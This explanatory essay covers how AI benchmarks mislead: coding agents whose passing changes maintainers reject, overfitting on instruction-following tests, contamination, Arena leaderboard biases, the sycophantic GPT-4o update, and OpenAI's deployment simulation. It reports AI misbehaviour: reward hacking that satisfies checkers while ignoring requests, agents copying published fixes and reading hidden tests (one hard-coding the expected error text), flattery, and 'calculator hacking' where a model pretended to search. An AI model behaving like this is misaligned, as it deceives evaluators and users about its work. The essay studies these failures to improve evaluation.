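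The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of the projects. If they were more lenient with those, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is somewhat too large. The gap varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the variation may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

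The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had a merge rate only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

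Whether each of these rejections means the tests wrongly passed a change depends on the target use. A clumsy fix is inadequate for a maintainer, who has to look after the code for years, but it may satisfy someone who only wants a script to stop crashing. Small complaints don't seem to explain most of the gap, though. METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable. Even when it counted every change above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted rates were only about half their automatic scores.

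The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new changes. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

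The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and its successors may do better. Co-author Joel Becker said AI is improving fast enough to close even large gaps quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. It is unclear from METR's data whether this gap was closing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference was a statistically insignificant 4.1 points among models that were the best available when released.

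The study also can't show whether the models learned to exploit what the tests leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. This could happen because training rewarded passing tests, or because a stronger model gets further with difficult issues without quite solving them.

### Why METR found few false rejections

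METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would also have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 of the failed changes, covering 27 issues. They found a mergeable change for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI had audited the same benchmark and found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

Much of the difference comes from how each group chose what to examine. OpenAI examined only tasks that its o3 model persistently failed, while METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check and were not selected that way.

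The two teams also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge the particular change that a test had rejected. OpenAI's engineers would count an ugly but working fix as correct, but a maintainer might still reject it.

The sample is also small. Even if METR had drawn the 27 issues at random, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The tests passed about 56% of the five models' changes on the issues in the study. If maintainers would have merged 19% of the changes that failed, the adjusted gap would shrink from about 24 points to about 12. METR's 3.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often SWE-bench Verified rejects good work, but false rejections are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Tests that wrongly reject some changes over names can still pass changes with flaws they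 don't check for.

### Training on checkable instructions

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. By 2025, many leading model families scored above 80%, some with models small enough to run on a phone. For *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues wrote 58 new types of instruction and added them to unpublished messages from real chatbot users. On the resulting benchmark, IFBench, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

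Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted, learning IFEval's 25 types of instruction without the general skill. The drop alone doesn't show this, because many of the new instructions are also harder. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires at least ten palindromes. The team's training experiments are better evidence. One kept the instruction types the same and changed only the numbers. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different numbers consistently did worse than models trained on the tested range.

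The team also used the checking programs to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each answer that passes. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar instructions. But its score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge assesses general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One over-trained model was asked to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and to include several unrelated words in its answer. It repeatedly printed the required words and never mentioned the flowers.

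Like IFEval, IFBench uses programs that check only whether an answer follows the added instruction. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges rate from 1 to 10 how well answers dealt with the user's actual request. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 9.33 on one request. When the team added an instruction to include exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this reply 2.00, but it got full credit on IFBench. Among the leading models in the study, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers.

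Yoon and colleagues then trained five small model configurations on the automatic checks and compared them before and after training. They also tried their own method, CALIF, which adds a reward for staying close to the request.

| Average of five configurations | Instructions followed (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| After training on the checks alone | 44.9 | 3.0 |
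| After training with CALIF | 34.6 | 4.6 |

In the middle row, the models got much better at what the programs check and worse at answering the request, which is close to a direct measurement of Goodhart's law. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because an instruction to use only words whose length is a prime number would spoil almost any answer. A few IFBench instructions tell the model not to answer the request. But CALIF's results show that models can follow more instructions without giving worse answers on average.

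CALIF estimates how likely the model would have been to give the same answer before this training, if it had seen only the user's request. It adds a bonus when that likelihood falls within a normal range. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded a higher likelihood, the models learned to exploit this extra criterion too, by repeating predictable phrases that raised the likelihood but did not improve the answers. To prevent this, the team had to withhold the whole reward from answers above the range, and the resulting method lost more than half of the gain in instruction following.

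Replacing a familiar test with an unfamiliar one helps only for a while. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, the best score had reached 82.9% by May 2026. Ai2's post quotes a staff member of Artificial Analysis calling IFBench unusually resistant to saturation. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its general index because it no longer separated the best models well enough. By November, another replacement had appeared, *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads its instructions over several turns of a conversation. Even the strongest model follows all of them on fewer than half of the tasks that a program can check.

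### Remembering the solution

GPT-5.2 raised its score by recalling Django's `edit_only` parameter. The parameter was the right one, so the tests correctly accepted it. But this success is poor evidence of how well the model would handle a bug in a private project whose release notes it had never seen.

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its prompts and elicit memorized details. All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. Given only a task number and part of a one-line description, GPT-5.2 named the file, the method and the exact condition that Django's developers had added. Gemini reproduced another task's description and fix from the task number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and its prompts could have revealed them, OpenAI used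 another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

These examples prove that the models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training, but not how much this raised their scores, since a model might have solved those tasks anyway. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from that benchmark.

Memory is also part of what makes a model useful. A developer who maintains a Django website benefits if the agent knows Django's history. That knowledge helps little with a company's private code, so a contaminated score overstates usefulness more for work on private code than for work on popular public software.

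### Copying the solution during the test

An agent with internet access may be able to look up the fix instead of remembering it. Jain's post for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read each run and judged whether the agent had worked out the solution or found it. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix. Most of these agents found it on the public web, and a smaller group found it in the project's stored history, which still contained later versions of the code. In a few cases on Cursor's tests, agents got hold of the hidden tests, and one wrote the error text the tests checked for directly into its code.

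Cursor then reran the benchmark with the later history removed and almost all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Newer models are apparently better at both finding existing solutions and writing their own, although the scores of OpenAI's models generally fell less.

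The two results for Opus 4.8 together suggest that it often copied fixes it could have produced itself. Retrieved solutions made up about 55 points of its original score (63% of 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points when access was blocked. That drop is only a rough measure of copying, because the block also kept the agent from reading documentation, which developers normally do.

Looking up a published fix is good practice when one exists, but it becomes gaming when a reader takes the score as a prediction of how the agent will handle new bugs, which have no published fix. Jain therefore recommends that testers decide which behaviour to measure, restrict the agent's access to match, and report the restrictions with the score. Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, CursorBench, partly because agents can keep their usual tools when the answers are not public.

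### Fuller tests of cars and code

Car makers exploited a fixed laboratory test for decades before regulators added a road test. Until 2017, the European Union approved cars with the New European Driving Cycle, in which every car followed the same pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes in a laboratory. Manufacturers tuned engines to that pattern and took advantage of loose rules on tyres and vehicle weight. Volkswagen went further, installing software that fully switched on the pollution controls only when it detected the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by less than 10% in 2001 but by about 40% in 2015. In 2017 the EU introduced a new laboratory cycle and added a road test for fine particles and nitrogen oxides, the pollutants that Volkswagen's software had concealed. For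 the road test, a car carries a portable analyser through real traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. Manufacturers can no longer tune a car to one known pattern, and newer diesel cars emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road. But traffic and weather make the results harder to repeat, which is partly why regulators at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The road test also covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a car can still pollute more outside that range.

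The coding benchmark FrontierCode also moves closer to real conditions, by testing whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. The company Cognition built the first version with more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. They kept the task descriptions to about a third of the length of SWE-bench Pro's and wrote detailed grading criteria.

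Some criteria are *blockers*, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to the score. The grader runs hidden tests and checks which files the agent changed and how much it changed them. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. An AI reviewer assesses style and design.

Other parts of the method are meant to prevent false rejections. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the function names and error messages that the agent chose, which would have kept the tests from rejecting many correct solutions to the pylint task. Each task's author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to write a good solution that the criteria would reject.

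Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of false positives (bad work accepted) and in another as fewer misclassifications overall. The difference matters because a stricter grader can reduce false positives while rejecting more good work.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) goes further in the same direction. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a request reports a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a parallel part. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

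Cognition is right that the wider spread of scores means the new version separates models more, but it doesn't show that the criteria match what users need. The reference solutions also change 89% more lines than before, so the published scores can't show how much of the drop comes from larger tasks and how much from stricter grading.

One objection to this remedy is that each added criterion specifies the task further, so it can reject good work as well as catch bad work that the other criteria miss. Suppose each blocker wrongly rejects 2% of good changes, independently of the others. Seven blockers would reject 13% of good changes, and ten would reject 18%. Adding blockers could therefore reduce false acceptances but increase the total grading error.

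One of Cognition's examples shows how hard it can be to tell a useful criterion from an over-specified one. The agent has to create a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text, but the change fails a blocker because, according to the maintainer, the lines could end up in different places if someone later changes the function. This is a real defect for a maintainer, but for a user who cares only about what the program prints, the verdict is a false rejection.

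Cognition argues that an agent can reasonably infer the unstated criteria from the request and the existing code. That is a better standard than matching the original developer's choices, and it rules out cases like the unstated ban in AM-Bench's meeting task, but people may still disagree about what is reasonable to infer. The maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so even maintainers of the same project may not agree on which criteria are essential. Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Outsiders can't repeat this check because Cognition, which also sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

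The private tasks offer some protection against memorized solutions, and version 1.1 also addressed copying. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents could use the internet, but any run flagged for consulting a source that contained the solution scored zero.

An experiment with written documents suggests that fuller criteria are also harder to exploit in training. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a model drafts a document that must meet format and content requirements for each section. A document that meets every formatting requirement but has no meaningful content scores close to zero. Models trained on these tasks were much less prone to neglect the main request than models trained on the kind of checks Pyatkin and colleagues used. However, an AI judge decides whether the content requirements are met, and its agreement with human annotators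 was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the judge makes mistakes, a model could still learn to satisfy it without giving readers what they need.

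## What goes wrong when a benchmark copies traffic

Benchmark designers could avoid artificial requests by testing models on a random sample of a product's logs. If that product's traffic is the target use, the representativeness error would be close to zero. Copying traffic involves three separate choices, and a problem with one is no reason to drop the other two. The designer uses requests that real people wrote, weights them by how often they occur, and judges answers by users' reactions.

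### Easy requests

Much of what people ask a chatbot is easy for any strong model, so a random sample contains few requests on which one strong model would do better than another. Suppose two models always succeed on the same 90% of requests, but on the remaining 10% one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%. A random test of 200 requests would contain about 20 of the harder ones, and the better model would lead by about four correct answers, which could easily be chance. On a test of 200 harder requests, it would lead by about 40.

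This kind of tie appears on Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*. That gap implies users would prefer Grok's answer about 51% of the time. On prompts Arena classed as expert-level, Claude led 1,545 to 1,440, which implies users would prefer its answer about 65% of the time. Expert prompts made up only 5.5% of the total, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), so they hardly affected the general ranking.

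A random sample can also put models in a misleading order. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared two tests of 250 prompts, both drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One was a random sample, and the other came from the topics whose prompts a language model had rated highest on seven qualities, such as complexity and domain knowledge. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers to both. The model rankings from the selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.915 with those from Arena's human voters, compared with 0.455 for the random prompts.

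Ties don't explain most of that difference. The random prompts still separated 75.6% of model pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 86.7% for the selected ones. When both answers to a trivial request are good enough, an AI judge may have little besides style to compare.

The selection also tends to remove vague requests along with easy ones, because one of the seven qualities was whether a prompt asks for a well-defined output without any ambiguity. But a vague request such as "fix the login bug" can be very hard. A filter that treats completeness as part of difficulty brings back the overly complete requests that copying traffic was supposed to avoid.

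Saturation by easy requests is a reason not to weight requests by how often they occur, but only for some purposes. Real users wrote the expert prompts too, so a tester can keep realistic requests and give the difficult ones more weight. A company whose customers mostly ask easy questions should treat tied models as equally good for its needs and buy the cheaper one.

### Rare failures

A model can pass a large random sample without a single serious failure and still fail many people. Let r be the share of conversations in which the model fails seriously, and let n be the number of conversations that a tester draws at random. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for r:

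(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is approximately −r, which gives

r ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 10,000 sampled conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 150,000 serious failures every week. To bring the upper limit down to one per million, a tester would need three million conversations without a failure.

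The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader notices only half, the limit doubles to 600 per million. Some failures are hard to see in a transcript. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and made no backup, and the user noticed only after running it. A grader who read just the request and the code could easily have passed the answer.

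Rare failures are another reason not to weight requests by frequency, but they don't count against using realistic requests, since the request for a macro was as realistic as any other. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) say that mirroring real users and including enough high-risk prompts are goals "in genuine tension". Sampling extra risky requests and reweighting the results eases the tension, but some dangerous situations are so rare that a company's logs may contain no examples. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore also use prompts written by experts and by language models.

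### Requests missing from the logs

People tend to stop sending requests that fail, so logs can heavily overrepresent the tasks an assistant already does well. Suppose customers need two kinds of help equally often, and each customer stops asking for either kind after it first fails. If the assistant's success rate on a task is u, a customer sends an average of 1/(1 − u) requests for it before giving up. That is 20 requests for a task with a 95% success rate but only 1.1 for a task with a 10% success rate. The logs would then contain 18 times as many requests for the first task, and the assistant would succeed on about 91% of logged requests. Its success rate would be 52.5% if the two tasks were weighted equally, to match what customers need.

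Real users may be more patient than this, and the effect is hard to measure because nobody logs the requests people decide not to send. Reweighting can't solve the problem if almost everyone has given up on a task, since too few examples remain.

Traffic also depends on who uses the product. Just over half of the prompts on Arena in mid-2025 were in English, and 26% involved coding, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. CursorBench takes its tasks from sessions by Cursor's own engineers, as Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. People who build coding agents probably use them differently from most of Cursor's customers.

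When models improve, people bring them new kinds of work. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" attracted so many people to Arena that requests for pictures turned up in comparisons of text-only models, and Arena had to filter those votes out. By spring 2025, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less often a year earlier. In 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a new model built for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

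This drift is hard to measure because testers also change how they collect and label requests. The average CursorBench task roughly doubled in size between the first and third versions. Jain links this growth to developers' growing ambitions, but Cursor also chose to add harder tasks. On Arena, the share of prompts that ask a model to follow particular instructions fell in 2025, mainly because LMArena switched to a stricter classifier. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, which brought longer and harder prompts into the ranking.

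Selection and drift are reasons not to take weights from logs or assume that logs contain every kind of request that matters. They aren't objections to representativeness, which concerns the target use rather than the traffic. A tester interested in work that people don't yet send to AI models has to look for requests elsewhere, as GDPval did.

### Private logs

Companies usually can't publish their users' conversations, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are representative or the grades are right. Epoch AI lists CursorBench results, for example, but copies them from Cursor's own leaderboard. Cursor's models compete on that leaderboard, and many of the tasks come from the company's internal code. Sheahan's examples have a milder form of this problem. Sheahan redacted users' words and rephrased the AI judges' findings to protect the users, so readers can't judge for themselves whether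 ChatGPT behaved badly.

Some testers would keep their tasks secret even without a privacy problem. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their grading standards but not their prompts, because they expect developers to optimise for any prompts they can see. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for all organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process, including Arena, although the public supplies its votes.

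A test that its owner keeps secret is hard to check, whether the requests in it are real or invented, so closed data isn't a reason to reject realistic requests, frequency weights or user approval. Real requests can be public if users consent. The developers in SWE-chat agreed to share their sessions, and LMArena released 140,000 conversations in 2025.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

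Chatbot Arena, started in 2023 and later renamed LMArena and then Arena, copies traffic in all three ways. A user types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The user then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both, and sees the models' names only after voting.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score S and chooses the scores that best explain all the votes together. The chance that model A beats model B is:

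P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as matchups with other models link them.

Having users judge the replies avoids over-specified graders, because users can approve of an answer that nobody expected. But people who ask a question often don't know the answer, so they can judge whether a reply is clear and pleasant more easily than whether it is true.

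### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering two million votes and 243 models. In the first three months of 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A company could see every variant's score and publish only the best one. Many of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the study began because they suspected that Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

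The highest-scoring variant may be better liked, or it may have scored highest by chance. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of chance alone by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the luckier of two identical copies benefits from that noise.

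The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives its simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The scores of the identical copies suggest a figure in between. Their margins of error were about ±20 points, so the standard error was about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, enough to win 53% of votes against an equal opponent. This estimate includes only the gain from luck, which new votes would remove.

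If voters really prefer one model's answers, collecting new votes won't remove that model's advantage. In April 2025, the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version Meta had customised for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly released version separately. The Decoder reports the operators' general defence, which is that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". This is right only to the extent that people prefer the answers that serve them best.

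Singh and colleagues also found that Arena's data was shared unevenly. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To test how the data affects training, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI judge's verdict on a fixed set doesn't show a gain among live voters. Still, the result is consistent with the training having taught the model to suit one test more than to be generally useful.

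LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It still changed several rules. From May 2025, if more than 10 variants had been in testing, a score stayed provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived (LMArena, 2025). In September, it extended a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons while the official list named only 47.

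*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly recommended publishing every variant's score and setting a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. In its 2025 policy, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard, but it now promises only "a fraction" of the data, so outsiders can check the method more easily than the ranking.

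Selective reporting would also inflate exam scores if candidates could sit the exam 27 times in private, so the problem doesn't come from using real requests or frequency weights. The customised Llama 4 model is evidence against grading by user approval, since a company can train a model directly for approval.

### Length, formatting and tone

Arena's own researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured how much voters reward style as well as content in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. The model then estimates how much of each win is associated with style and how much with the system that wrote the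 answer.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later adjusted for emojis and tone as well. Their coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the coefficients for headings (0.029) and a very positive tone (0.0285). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Llama 4 model lost places once the ranking accounted for style and tone.

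These analyses are observational, so they can't show that adding words or cheerfulness would win votes. A longer answer may win because it includes an explanation the user needs, and the adjustment would then remove real quality along with padding. The 64% is also a raw figure, and some of it may come from better models having a warmer tone. An adjustment also can't remove a bias that nobody has measured. In May 2026, Arena found two more biases in the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

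Recording what users do instead of asking for their votes has similar problems. Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. At first, one signal measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the calculation in September to give agents credit for getting things right the first time.

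### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the problem can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

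Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The new model did well, and the company's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the model.

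The trial was about as representative as a test can be, because real users brought their own requests in their natural proportions. But it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal OpenAI had just added to the training. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. The episode is therefore evidence against using user approval as the grader, but it doesn't weaken the case for representative requests.

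OpenAI noticed the problem within days by watching early use, including users' feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release even when user trials look favourable. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an extra trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback.

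Users' reactions can still help testers decide which conversations to examine. The AI judges that Sheahan describes look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour in these conversations as in others. A user's annoyance leads to a check instead of a low mark, so the model doesn't earn credit for pleasing people. The method is less suited to finding sycophancy, because a flattered user may end the conversation in a better mood.

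## Realistic and constructed tests of safety

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update showed that a test with realistic requests can still miss a harmful behaviour that nobody is grading. Testers who do look for harmful behaviour have to choose between measuring how often a model will misbehave in use and finding out whether it can misbehave in a particular way at all.

Like usefulness, the overall frequency of misbehaviour is a weighted average, with h(x) as the share of situations of type x in which the model misbehaves:

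H = Σ p(x) h(x)

Estimating H requires a representative sample, or at least known weights. Showing that a behaviour is possible requires only one situation where h(x) is above zero, which the tester may have to construct if the logs contain no example. A constructed test measures h(x) for that one situation and leaves p(x) unknown. If a model misbehaves in 96% of runs of a scenario, the harm could still be common or almost nonexistent, depending on how often similar situations arise.

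### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating these frequencies before a model's release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers start with recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details. They pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one, including the old model's reply. The unreleased model then writes a new reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

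An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet tracked, which the team adds to its list of categories. An AI grader with fixed instructions then decides whether each reply belongs in each category. The share of replies in a category is its forecast rate. After the release, the same grader assesses a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the team compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

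The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the others concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. For example, GPT-5.2 had produced about 18 hateful replies per 100,000. The team replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 and correctly forecast an increase, but the forecast of 25 per 100,000 was lower than the actual rate after release, which was 39.

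The same grader produces both rates, so comparing them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. In the two-error formula, replaying traffic reduces the representativeness error but not the grading error.

### The accuracy of the forecasts

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast rates were usually close to actual rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

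Williams and colleagues also checked how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases cover only harmful content and are pooled from three launches. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and Challenging Prompts in 2 of 4.

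Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in one category, extremism. The rate of unsafe replies to those prompts was 0.0% for every model, so the test could not show any change. Without extremism, the counts would be 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, which is too small a difference to mean much. The zeros are still a weakness of the older test, because extremist replies in real use became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

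For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the size of the errors. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the actual rate than two simpler forecasts did.

| Categories | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

The 8 of 11 result overstates the simulation's advantage, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast across all 20 categories, and the results did not support it. The comparison with Challenging Prompts favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in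 that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

The best argument for the method may be that it can find faults nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An audit of replayed conversations found this fault, so OpenAI could have caught it before the release. But the team ran the audit after the release, and one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the method would find others. The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

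To trace such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

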